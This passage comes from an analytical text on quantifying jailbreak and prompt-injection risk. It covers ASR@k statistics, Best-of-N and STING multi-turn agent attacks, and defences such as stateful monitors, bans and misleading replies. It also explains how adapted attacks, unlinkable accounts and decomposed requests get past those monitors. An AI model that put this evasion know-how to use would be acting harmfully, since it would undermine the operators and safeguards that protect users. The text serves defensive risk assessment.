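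For a given average success rate, ASR@k is highest when all goals are equally difficult. When difficulty varies, a few easy goals account for most of the average, and further attempts at a goal the attacker has already reached do not raise ASR@k. If attempts are independent, putting a benchmark's average into the formula will therefore overestimate how often attackers reach a particular goal.

The formula does suit an attacker who will settle for any goal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who picks a new harmful request at random for every attempt. Each attempt then has the average chance of success across all requests. If that average is 1 percent, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, however much the chance varies between requests.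 Someone who wants the address of any customer of the shop is therefore in a better position than someone who wants one particular customer's address.

### Deriving the Beta formula

Let θ be the chance that one attempt at a given goal succeeds. Across goals, θ follows a Beta distribution with density θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1) / B(α, β), where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. For a goal with a known θ, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)ᵏ. The share of goals that the attacker has not reached after k attempts is the average of this over all θ:

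1 − ASR@k = ∫ (1 − θ)ᵏ × θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1) dθ / B(α, β) = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The factor (1 − θ)ᵏ only raises the second exponent by k, so the integral is the same constant with β + k in place of β. Each increase of β by 1 multiplies the constant by β / (α + β), which gives

ASR@k = 1 − [β / (α + β)] × [(β + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1) / (α + β + k − 1)].

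Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all earlier ones failed. Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), the first attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time. After ten failures the chance of success falls to 0.1 / 20, or 0.5 percent, and after 90 failures to 0.1 percent. It falls because goals that have withstood 90 attempts are more likely to be hard ones, not because the target has become stronger.

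### Power laws and the hardest goals

When the number of attempts, k, is large, the share of goals not reached is roughly proportional to k^(−α). This is a power law, which means that multiplying k by a fixed factor always multiplies the share by a fixed factor. If α is 0.1, ten times as many attempts reduce the share by only about a fifth.

John Hughes and colleagues reported a power law in 2024 for Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a program sends randomly altered copies of a request, for example with some letters capitalised, until one works. They found that

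−log(ASR@k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model. When ASR@k is close to 100 percent, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests that the model still resists.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this power law is puzzling, because each further attempt at a request multiplies the chance of total failure by 1 − p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance of total failure should therefore shrink exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Across 159 harmful requests, they found that it did shrink exponentially for each request, while the average followed a power law.

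They traced the difference to a heavy tail of very hard requests. After k attempts, an attacker has probably reached every goal with a p well above 1/k, so most of the remaining goals have a smaller p. How fast the average falls depends on how many such goals there are. For instance, if the values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of unreached goals after k attempts would be exactly 1 / (k + 1), a power law with exponent 1. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1).

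The theory also explains why success against Llama 3 8B, an exception, rose faster than any power law. The attackers had jailbroken this model on every request within their budget, so no tail of very hard requests slowed the rise in the average success rate.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Making 1,000 attempts at every goal is expensive. In January 2026, Feng and colleagues proposed a method that needs about a tenth as many. A tester makes n attempts at each goal, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The estimate for a larger number of attempts N is then

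ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α.

In the Beta example, ASR@100 is 22 percent and α is 0.1, so the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 38 percent, close to the exact value of 37 percent.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three kinds of attack, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, both now old) and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The largest error across the 12 combinations was about 6 points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, had an average error of 12.04 points. It fails because, when all 100 attempts at a request are unsuccessful, it assumes that every later attempt will be too. In one combination, it predicted 77 percent and the Beta method predicted 89 percent, while the true figure was 93 percent.

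The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first attempt than text from a model trained to attack, but more often within fifteen attempts. Someone who compared only first attempts would have picked the wrong attack for an attacker who can make many.

Even a good fit provides little information about goals that no attempt reached in the test. A goal that no input can reach and a goal that is reached once in 10,000 attempts will usually both show 0 successes in 100 attempts. Feng and colleagues offer a variant in which a share π of the goals is unreachable, so that ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. The analyst may have to choose between the versions by looking at how the system works. For example, the variant is right for refunds above 100 euros because the shop's payment system rejects them all.

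### The dispute over the power law

In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli disputed that the exponent is fixed. In Biroli's measurements, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli's model assumes that the logarithm of a request's success rate roughly follows a bell curve. Under that assumption, very hard requests are rarer than under a Beta distribution, and attackers do better over long campaigns than a fixed power law predicts.

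Biroli compared the new model with the Beta method on two small Qwen models, fitting each method to at most 100 attempts per request and predicting results for up to 10,000. The new model's predictions for the share of requests that had not yet succeeded were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for the Beta method. On the smaller Qwen model, however, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. The choice of method therefore hardly matters for a customer with 40 mails, but could matter for a developer whose attackers can send millions of queries.

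Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually turns into an exponential curve. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests in a test. Once attackers have succeeded on all but the hardest request, the average follows that request's curve.

Biroli's experiments also show how much these figures depend on the judge. People who checked the smaller model's replies confirmed only 14 percent of the jailbreaks reported by one automated judge, but 79 percent of those reported by another. Biroli's advantage over the Beta method still held with the stricter judge. Repetition magnifies judging errors. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200, 39 percent of goals will appear to have been achieved within 100 attempts even if none has. A tester who reports ASR@100 should therefore check the successes by hand or use an end condition that can be verified from a payment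 log.

### When the attacker learns between attempts

These formulas assume that every attempt at a given goal has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. Biroli notes that attacks which revise a prompt step by step fall outside the model. In the return-number example, the attacker's first mail cannot get a refund and the second always does, so no single p describes both. Jain and colleagues' attackers without history won no battles, so a prediction based on them would have been far too low for the attackers who could see the history.

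Repeated attempts can also raise the chance of success by less than the formula assumes. If the shop's filter always produces the same result for the same email, sending that email 100 times gives the attacker only one chance to get past the filter. Success at one goal can also make success at others more likely, since wording that wins one refund may win the next 19.

A more general formula allows for all of this. Let hⱼ be the hazard at attempt j, which is the chance that attempt j succeeds given that all earlier attempts failed. Then

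ASR@k = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ).

The hazard is the chance that an attempt succeeds, given that all earlier attempts failed. It is constant if every attempt has the same chance of success. It falls when goals differ in difficulty, because attackers achieve the easy ones early and the harder ones remain. It tends to rise when an attacker learns. These two effects can cancel out, so a constant hazard does not prove that the attacker learned nothing. To test for learning, a tester has to compare attackers who see the system's replies with attackers who do not.

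### Measuring the time to the first success

Medical researchers use hazards to study how long patients survive, and call the method survival analysis. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, apply it to attacks on agents. Their attacking program, STING, tries one plan after another, and they record the number of the first plan that works. The discovery curve D(s) is the share of goals that the attacker has reached by plan s. They summarise it in a single number, the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD), which adds up the curve as far as the largest number of plans allowed:

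RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(S).

Suppose an attacker has ten goals and may try up to five plans for each. Against agent A, the attacker reaches two goals with the first plan, two with the second, one with the third and one with the fifth. Against agent B, the attacker reaches one goal with the third plan, two with the fourth and three with the fifth.

| Plan | Discovery, A | Hazard, A | Discovery, B | Hazard, B |
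|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2/10 | 0% | 0/10 |
| 2 | 40% | 2/8 | 0% | 0/10 |
| 3 | 50% | 1/6 | 10% | 1/10 |
| 4 | 50% | 0/5 | 30% | 2/9 |
| 5 | 60% | 1/5 | 60% | 3/7 |
| **RMJD** | **2.2** | | **1.0** | |

Both agents have an ASR@5 of 60 percent, but the attacker needs more plans against B, and the RMJD reflects this. B's hazard is also still rising at the fifth plan, which suggests that a longer test would reveal many more successes. The RMJD does not show this rise, so an analyst should look at the whole curve before deciding when to stop a test.

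In each example, the attacker never reached four of the goals. Statisticians call such cases censored, because the test ended before showing whether or when the attacker would have succeeded. A ban that cuts a campaign short also censors any goals the attacker has not yet reached. Talokar and colleagues use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that includes each goal in the hazard calculation only while the attacker was still trying to reach it.

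STING simulates a user who wants an agent to do something harmful. One language model invents a harmless-looking persona and divides the task into phases. A second model talks to the agent, and after each reply two judges report whether the agent refused and whether it completed the phase. Talokar and colleagues used 44 harmful tasks, each worded four ways, making 176 prompts. STING could try up to ten plans per prompt, with up to ten turns per plan.

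The baseline for STING was sending the original request once. The score measures how fully an agent passed the checks for a harmful task, such as whether it used the right tools in the right order.

| Agent's model | Single prompt | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 67.8% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 57.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 47.6% | 50.9% |
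| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 29.7% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 28.0% | 32.3% |

STING roughly doubled the score for three of the models but made little difference for Gemini 3 Flash, which had already complied with many of the single prompts. The last five plans added only a few points each, so most of the harm came from the earlier plans.

The comparison gives STING an advantage, however, because Talokar and colleagues took its best score from up to 100 messages, while the single prompt had one chance. Dividing the task, adapting to replies and trying more often all contribute to the gain, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Repetition alone is not enough, because a multi-turn method designed for chat models did worse than single prompts on all five agents, even with five plans.

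Analysts can also use hazards to estimate the effect of one factor while holding the goal constant. Talokar and colleagues did this for language. With Gemini 3 Flash, attacks in Urdu had 1.18 to 2.08 times the hazard of attacks in English. With Qwen3-Next, attacks in Telugu had 0.44 to 0.74 times the hazard of attacks in English, partly because the agent used its tools less well. Using a less common language is therefore not a reliable advantage against agents, although earlier studies found that it was against chat models.

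### What developers report

With each major release, developers publish a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks. VentureBeat compared these documents and found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, gave prompt-injection results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, while documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta did not. The table includes figures for an earlier model from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and for three newer models from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

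| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | not given | 78.6% after 200 |
| Fable 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5, same benchmark as Fable 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% after 15 |
| Fable 5.1, same benchmark as Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% after 15 |

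The simple formula can mislead, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. At 4.7 percent per attempt, it predicts a 38 percent chance of success after ten attempts, which is close to the actual figure, but 99 percent after 100, which is far too high. A better match comes from assuming that each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of success for 63 percent of the goals and no chance for the rest. This gives 4.7, 34 and 63 percent after one, ten and 100 attempts. Three figures cannot prove that the remaining goals are unreachable, and some might be reached after 1,000 attempts.

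Attackers' success rate against Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the type of task. After 200 attempts, they had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases on a graphical interface without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them, but they never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. Averaging the results would misstate the risk in both settings.

The newer benchmark comes from public competitions in which people tried to hijack agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the first competition, which the security firm Gray Swan ran with several developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NIST, such competitions show how well models withstand attacks. For the version of the benchmark in the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked on many models and replayed them in 37 scenarios.

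An "attempt" on this benchmark is therefore an item from a fixed list, and the attacker learns nothing between items. Anthropic warns that such lists can give a false sense of security. The low rate for Fable 5.1 rests on five successes in about 7,100 runs, so the true rate on this list could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.16 percent. Attackers succeeded most often on graphical interfaces, in 4.1 percent of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3 percent in coding and 0.0 percent in other tool use. The shop's agent belongs in the last group, but the benchmark doesn't test it against a customer who rewrites each mail after reading the reply.

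Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz reviewed it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A single average success rate gives almost no indication of how much repeated attempts help an attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77 percent of the time on average. Even if attempts are independent, ASR@100, the share of goals achieved at least once in 100 attempts, could range from about 4 percent, if attacks always succeed for a few goals and never for the rest, to 98 percent, if all goals are equally easy.

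The success rate reported for a test with many attempts may still be the rate per attempt. In a browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported a success rate of 1.4 percent with improved safeguards. This is the share of individual attacks that worked. It is not an ASR@100, which would be the share of environments in which at least one of the 100 attempts worked.

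### Expected loss for the support agent

The shop calculates the expected loss per campaign by multiplying the chance that a campaign succeeds by the loss if it does. It starts with the opportunist, who can send up to 40 mails to win a refund on one order. Staff run 50 test campaigns, each seeking a refund on a 100-euro order that the policy does not cover, using an attacking program that reads each reply before writing the next mail. Six campaigns win a refund, so ASR@40 is 12 percent and the expected loss is 12 euros per campaign. With only 50 campaigns, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 24 percent for the success rate, and from about 5 to 24 euros for the expected loss.

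The shop also runs 50 campaigns to obtain another customer's address, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 5.8 percent, 50 failures in a row would still happen 5 percent of the time, so the test cannot confidently rule out any lower rate. (A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of failures.) At 5,000 euros per address, the expected loss could be as high as 290 euros per campaign. This goal may therefore cost the shop more than the one that six campaigns reached, even though no test campaign achieved it.

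Even a long run of failed attacks does not rule out a later success. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood about 6,000 attempts, and argues that these failures guarantee nothing against a more sophisticated attacker. Against attackers of the same kind, the same results make a success rate above 0.05 percent per attempt unlikely. But at that rate, an attacker who sends 600 emails would still have a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

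For the fraud group, the shop uses its decision process for gift messages and a plan in which the group places one 5-euro test order, then places 19 large orders only if the refund arrives.

| What happens | Probability | Average loss to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| No refund on the test order, so the group stops | 76% | 0 euros |
| Refund, and the agent is susceptible | 16% | 1,525 euros |
| Refund, but the agent is not susceptible | 8% | 195 euros |

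The expected loss is about 260 euros, although the shop will usually lose either nothing or far more. If the group placed 20 large orders without testing first, the shop would expect to lose 480 euros. Testing first therefore reduces the shop's expected loss per campaign, but it also makes the campaign worthwhile for the group. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 20 percent chance that the agent is susceptible. At 5 percent the expected loss is about 80 euros, and at 40 percent it is about 500.

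To get a yearly figure, the shop has to multiply these losses by the number of campaigns a year, which is even harder to estimate because its log does not label campaigns. Thirty opportunists and two fraud groups a year would cost it about 880 euros. With between 10 and 50 opportunists, their share of the loss could be anywhere from 50 to 1,200 euros, given the uncertainty in the success rate. None of these ranges allows for an attacker who is better than the test program.

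More testing would narrow the range for refunds fairly quickly, but the shop would need about 1,250 campaigns without a single success to bring the upper limit for addresses down to 12 euros per campaign. It would be easier to make the order system show delivery details only to the account that placed the order, a rule that holds however many emails an attacker sends.

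## Including the defender's responses

The shop's loss estimates assume that its system would treat an attacker's 600th email exactly like the first. A live target can change during a campaign because its software may keep records and its operator may step in.

| Response | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| Remember earlier requests | An input that would pass on its own may fail after forty similar ones |
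| Slow down replies | Fewer attempts fit into the campaign |
| Ban an account | The attacker has to stop or get another account |
| Send misleading replies | Feedback becomes less reliable |
| Patch a weakness | A method that used to work fails |
| Replace the model | Much of what the attacker has learned is out of date |

Testers who attack a frozen copy of the system leave out the defender's responses. The success rate they measure may be accurate for the first few attempts but far too high for a long campaign.

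### Defences that remember

The formal difference between defences with and without memory is small. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, write xₜ for the request at step t, and 1 for "reject" and 0 for "allow". A stateless defence C decides from the request alone:

C(xₜ) ∈ {0, 1}.

A stateful defence also uses a stored state S, which starts empty, and updates it after each request by a rule U:

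C(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁) ∈ {0, 1}, then Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ).

The shop's mail filter is stateless. A rule that sends the clerk the fourth refund claim on the same order would be stateful, and its state would be the number of claims so far.

The idea came from work on image classifiers. Someone who can only query a classifier usually has to send thousands of nearly identical images to find an adversarial example. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for that pattern instead of judging each image on its own. Its detector stores a compressed version of every image an account sends and raises an alarm when a new image is, on average, too close to the 50 most similar earlier ones. The paper set the threshold so that 0.1 percent of ordinary images would trigger the alarm, and assumed that the operator would cancel any account that triggered it.

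The natural way to measure such a defence is to count the accounts an attacker loses. The Boundary Attack succeeded every time, but it took about 14,700 queries and set off 288 alarms for each adversarial example. The most effective attack that Chen and colleagues designed against their own detector succeeded 76 percent of the time and set off 97 alarms. The detector cannot detect an attacker who practises offline. It also does not stop an attacker who would accept any misclassified image, because the classifier already got 8 percent of ordinary images wrong.

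*Blacklight* (2020) criticised the detector for clearing its memory after each alarm, which leaves it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with many accounts. The figures for the Boundary Attack support this criticism. The attack triggered one alarm in every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 stored images before it can react. An attacker can therefore make 50 queries from each new account without raising an alarm.

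An attacker also learns something about the detector from a ban. Chen and colleagues suggested delaying the ban, for example until the account's number of queries reaches the next power of two. The attacker then learns at most about 4.4 bits from each ban, but may need only half as many accounts.

Language models make this harder. Attackers can reword a request freely, honest users often ask similar things, and a campaign may run across many accounts, so the defender's memory has to cover all users' traffic. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor for this setting (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). It gives each request a suspicion score and clusters it with similar requests from all accounts. When a cluster contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack.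 About 99 percent of requests pass with almost no extra delay.

They tested it on hacking tasks that an attacking program had split between accounts, and mixed these with harmless conversations.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateless | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
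| 100 | Stateless | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Memory helped by only about ten percentage points, and both monitors caught fewer campaigns as the harmless traffic grew. At the last setting, an operator with a million conversations a day would refuse 14,700 harmless ones. In a two-month exercise with six testers, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack across accounts.

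Sabolić and colleagues tested a version of this monitor against programs that search for a jailbreak by trial and error and see only whether each query was allowed. On 35 harmful requests, it cut the success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking from 77 percent to 0, and that of PAIR from 80 to 9 percent. Once the monitor blocks a cluster, it refuses every query that falls into that cluster, so the program gets no more useful feedback. However, attacks that the researchers adapted to the defence had success rates of up to 100 percent. An analyst can therefore assume the defence helps against someone who downloads an existing attack program, but not against someone who knows about the monitor and has time to adapt an attack to it.

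### The race between success and a ban

Suppose each query has a probability p of success and a probability b of getting the account banned. The attacker keeps going until one or the other happens. The chance that success comes first is

p / (p + b).

With p at 0.1 percent and b at 1 percent, this is 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the attacker has A accounts that the defender cannot link, the chance that at least one succeeds is

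1 − (b / (p + b))ᴬ.

Five accounts give about 38 percent and fifty give about 99 percent.

The calculation assumes that all queries are independent, that p and b are the same on every account, and that a ban on one account doesn't affect the others. It also assumes the attacker has time to use up each account, which takes about 91 queries on average. Real campaigns break these assumptions in ways that can help or hurt the attacker. An attacker who learns what triggers bans will face a lower b on later accounts, but even fifty accounts won't help with a wording that the filter always rejects.

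As long as the attacker can keep replacing banned accounts, bans do not change the average number of queries needed for a success, which is 1/p, or 1,000. They do mean that the attacker loses an average of b/p accounts per success, here ten. This achieves very little if new accounts are free, but at 30 euros per account it adds an average of 300 euros to the cost of each success. Bans also matter little in a short campaign. For an attacker who sends only 40 queries from one account, they lower the chance of success from 3.9 to 3.3 percent.

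Linkability changes the result much more than a higher ban rate would. Suppose that each ban leads the operator, with probability L, to find and close all of the attacker's other accounts. With an unlimited supply of accounts, the attacker's chance becomes p / (p + Lb). For fifty accounts, the figures are almost the same:

| Chance that one ban exposes the other accounts | Attacker's chance of success |
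|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 9% |

Even an operator who makes the connection only one time in ten halves the attacker's chance.

### When the defender cannot link identities

The case where L is zero matters most for decomposition attacks, because the attacker can send each part of a forbidden task from a different account and combine the answers elsewhere. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) examines how well any defence could do under those conditions.

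Requests can be grouped in two ways. A linkable group contains the requests that the service can tell belong together, for instance because they come from one account. An access coalition contains the requests whose answers reach the same person or people who share them, and the harm depends on these coalitions. An attacker's requests from twenty unlinkable accounts form one coalition spread over twenty linkable groups. Requests from an office that shares an account may form one linkable group containing several coalitions.

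Sun and colleagues then imagine an ideal defender with unlimited computing power that sees every request so far and every group label. It may even know exactly what each request would contribute to a forbidden task, but it does not know who will combine the answers, and it has to decide before releasing them. No real monitor with the same information can do better.

Even this defender cannot always tell one attacker from several unrelated users. If three accounts each ask for one part of a three-part task, they may belong to one attacker or to three strangers. If the requests are identical in both cases, the defender has to treat both cases alike.

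#### One attempt

For an attacker who asks for each part once, Sun and colleagues derive the exact trade-off. Suppose a task has three parts, and honest users send 10, 20 and 40 requests for them. The attacker needs all three, so the defender should block the part that the fewest honest users want. Blocking it every time stops the attack and costs 10 honest requests. Blocking it in half of all campaigns, chosen at random, costs 5 on average and stops half of the attacks. In general, the lowest attack success rate that the defender can guarantee for every task is

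1 − B / D,

or zero if B exceeds D. B is the number of honest requests that the defender is prepared to block, and D is the number of honest requests for the least popular part, added up over all tasks.

The formula holds if the defender cannot distinguish the attacker's request from honest requests for the same part. The accounts sending the requests may make this distinction possible. If honest users keep returning through accounts that the service recognises, the defender can allow those accounts and block new ones. In the researchers' data, this stops every attack while refusing only 0.8 percent of the honest requests for the same parts. If honest users also arrive through new accounts, stopping every attack means refusing 17.5 percent of those honest requests.

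#### Retries

The favourable case holds only if the attacker cannot retry. When the defender can refuse no more than 1 percent of honest requests for the same parts, attack success rises from zero with one attempt per part to 37 percent with two and 92 percent with sixteen. The defender has to block all sixteen attempts to stop an attacker who will try sixteen times. Honest users who are refused also try again, so each one wrongly suspected uses up sixteen of the refusals allowed under the 1 percent limit.

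This increase depends on how the operator counts. If it counts people who never get an answer, however often they ask, the theoretical limit no longer changes with the number of retries. A simpler argument does not depend on the counting. Let rᵢ be the chance that the attacker's best way of asking for part i gets through, and R the number of independent attempts at each part. The attacker completes the task with probability

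[1 − (1 − r₁)ᴿ] × [1 − (1 − r₂)ᴿ] × …,

with one factor for each part. For three parts that each get through half the time, this is 13 percent with one attempt and 91 percent with five. It approaches 100 percent unless the defender blocks at least one part completely, and that means refusing honest users who want the same thing.

#### The experiments

To test the theory, Sun and colleagues started with 500 synthetic programming tasks related to hacking. They kept a task only if commercial models refused it as a whole, the attacker's own model could not do it alone, and the answers to its separate parts could be assembled into a working program. They also required at least ten harmless requests for every part, which left 91 tasks with 365 parts and 11,393 harmless requests.

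The ten policies compared ranged from no defence to one with perfect knowledge of what every request provided. To count as usable, a policy could refuse at most 1 percent of the harmless requests for the same parts and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. The best realistic policy within these limits still let attackers complete 97.6 percent of the tasks at the first attempt. On kinds of task that the defences had not seen before, attackers completed at least 99 percent after one attempt and 100 percent after two. The policy with perfect knowledge stopped no attacks when it kept a separate tally for each group. When it added up requests from all users, it stopped every attack but refused 22 percent of the harmless requests.

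One of the ten, an adaptation of the monitor by Brown and colleagues, blocked nothing at the setting that met both limits. The comparison is rather unfair to the original monitor, because the adaptation used a small language model as its judge and the original's published results all involve refusing well over 0.5 percent of harmless traffic. An operator who accepts more false blocks can get more protection than these experiments suggest.

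In another experiment, the attacker could present a request in several ways and saw only whether each attempt was allowed. An attacker that always used the same presentation had a median success rate of 47.2 percent across 3,072 simulated settings. One that used Thompson sampling to learn which presentation got through most often reached 99.4 percent. This feedback was nearly as useful as knowing the true rates in advance, which would have given 99.8 percent. The defences did not change while the attacker was learning, which made learning easier than it might be against a live service. Defenders gain no comparable knowledge, because they cannot tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user.

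#### What the result depends on

Several assumptions carry these results:

- The attacker can get new identities that the service cannot link, at no real cost.
- The attacker's requests look like honest requests for the same thing. The experiments enforce this by rotating which of the matching requests counts as the attacker's.
- Honest users want every part of the task. A part that nobody else asks for can be blocked without harming anyone.
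- The attacker combines the answers where the service can neither see nor prevent it.
- The operator will tolerate very few false blocks.

Nobody knows how often all of these hold in practice, because public data does not show who pools answers. Sun and colleagues describe their findings as evidence about a mechanism, not about how common such attacks are.

Each remedy they allow removes one of the assumptions. A service can link identities more reliably, for instance through payments or reputation. It can make new accounts or further attempts expensive. It can also control how its answers are used, by limiting which tools a user may run or by releasing results only into a restricted environment. All these measures make access harder for honest users or reduce their privacy.

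The shop is in a better position than a general chat service. Each refund belongs to a paid order, which gives the shop a link, and goes through the shop's own payment system, which gives it a point of control. Addresses are harder to protect, because an attacker can collect delivery details through several accounts and combine them outside the shop's systems. Restricting those details to the account that placed the order would solve this as well, without linking any accounts.

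### Misleading replies

A plain refusal gives an attacker useful feedback. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) proposes answering detected attacks with harmless text that makes the attack look successful.

Their attacker is a program that sends N prompts and uses an automated judge to pick out the promising replies. The attacker can then check at most K of these properly, because checking takes time. If the system blocks what it detects, the judge easily recognises the refusals, and in the worst case for the defender every reply left over is a real success. The attacker's chance then approaches 100 percent as N grows, as long as the defence misses some attacks and the judge notices some of the successes. Misleading replies fill the attacker's shortlist with fakes. However large N becomes, the chance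 of success is then at most

1 − (1 + m(1 − j) / [g(1 − m)])^(−K),

where m is the share of attacks that the defence misses, j the share of real successes that the judge overlooks, and g the share of misleading replies that the judge accepts.

If a defence misses 5 percent of attacks and blocks the rest, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99 percent chance of at least one success. If the defence instead answers the rest with fake successes, the attacker has to check which replies are real. Suppose the attacker first filters the replies with a judge that overlooks 10 percent of real successes and accepts 60 percent of fakes. An attacker who can then check only one reply has at most a 7 percent chance of finding a real success. That limit rises to 53 percent with ten checks and 98 percent with fifty, so the protection comes almost entirely from the effort of checking.

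Soosahabi and Namsani ran three attack programs on 50 harmful requests each, against two weak models behind the filter Llama Guard. When the defence blocked requests, the programs obtained harmful answers to between 6 and 20 percent of them. When it sent misleading replies instead, they obtained none in five of the six combinations of program and model, and 2 percent in the sixth. With misleading replies, one program, GPTFuzz, reported success in 48 of 50 runs against each model, but only one of those 96 successes was real. It stopped after about seven attempts, compared with 34 to 38 under blocking. Part of the benefit therefore comes from programs stopping at the first apparent success, which an attacker could change.

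Attackers can also use stricter judges, though they would then discard more real successes. The defender's method fails when attackers can easily check whether an attack worked, a case that the paper excludes from its model. Refunds are such a case, because the attacker can see whether the money arrives. The paper also did not test the effect on honest users, who would get a misleading reply whenever the detector wrongly flagged them. A customer who is told that a refund is on its way when nobody has approved it has good reason to complain, so the shop rules out the method.

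### Patching and false blocks

An operator can also remove a weakness after somebody has used it, and this can take little evidence. Given one example of each type of jailbreak, the two quickest methods in *Rapid Response* (2024) cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 15-fold.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version at the security company Sangfor. A team of AI agents writes about 4,000 training examples for each new threat, half of them harmless, and retrains a small filter. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

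An update starts only when staff have confirmed the threat and have at least 30 examples, so an attack that rarely succeeds, or that nobody reports, may never trigger one. Suppose a fraud group finds a weakness in the shop's agent and places one large order a day. If the shop takes seven days to notice and four more to get a patch, the group places 11 orders. Cutting the patch time to one day reduces this to eight, while noticing after one day reduces it to five, even with the four-day patch. The shop would therefore gain more from checking its payment log every morning than from a faster supplier.

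A patch can also be too broad. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collects 400 cases in which open models gave harmful answers. It tests each repair on 19 variations of the harmful request and on ten harmless requests that share its structure or key words. All four repair methods tested change a model's internal activity while it runs. Some repairs that stopped the harmful variations also made the model refuse many of the harmless requests, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. An operator who checks only the general score would miss the damage. Ming and colleagues' system is trained on harmless requests about the same subject to try to avoid such refusals, such as how to stop gambling when the threat concerns gambling.

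False blocks can easily cost more than the attacks. If the shop gets 200 genuine mails a day, an extra check that wrongly blocks 1 percent of them would cause 730 false blocks a year. At an assumed 5 euros each in staff time and annoyance, these would cost 3,650 euros, while the shop expects to lose about 880 euros a year to refund fraud.

### Choosing a defence as a leader-and-follower game

Attackers react to defences, so the shop cannot compare its options by how each would have done against last year's attacks. A Stackelberg game accounts for this reaction. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) defines it as a game in which a leader commits to an action, and a follower observes that action and picks a best response. The leader anticipates that response when choosing.

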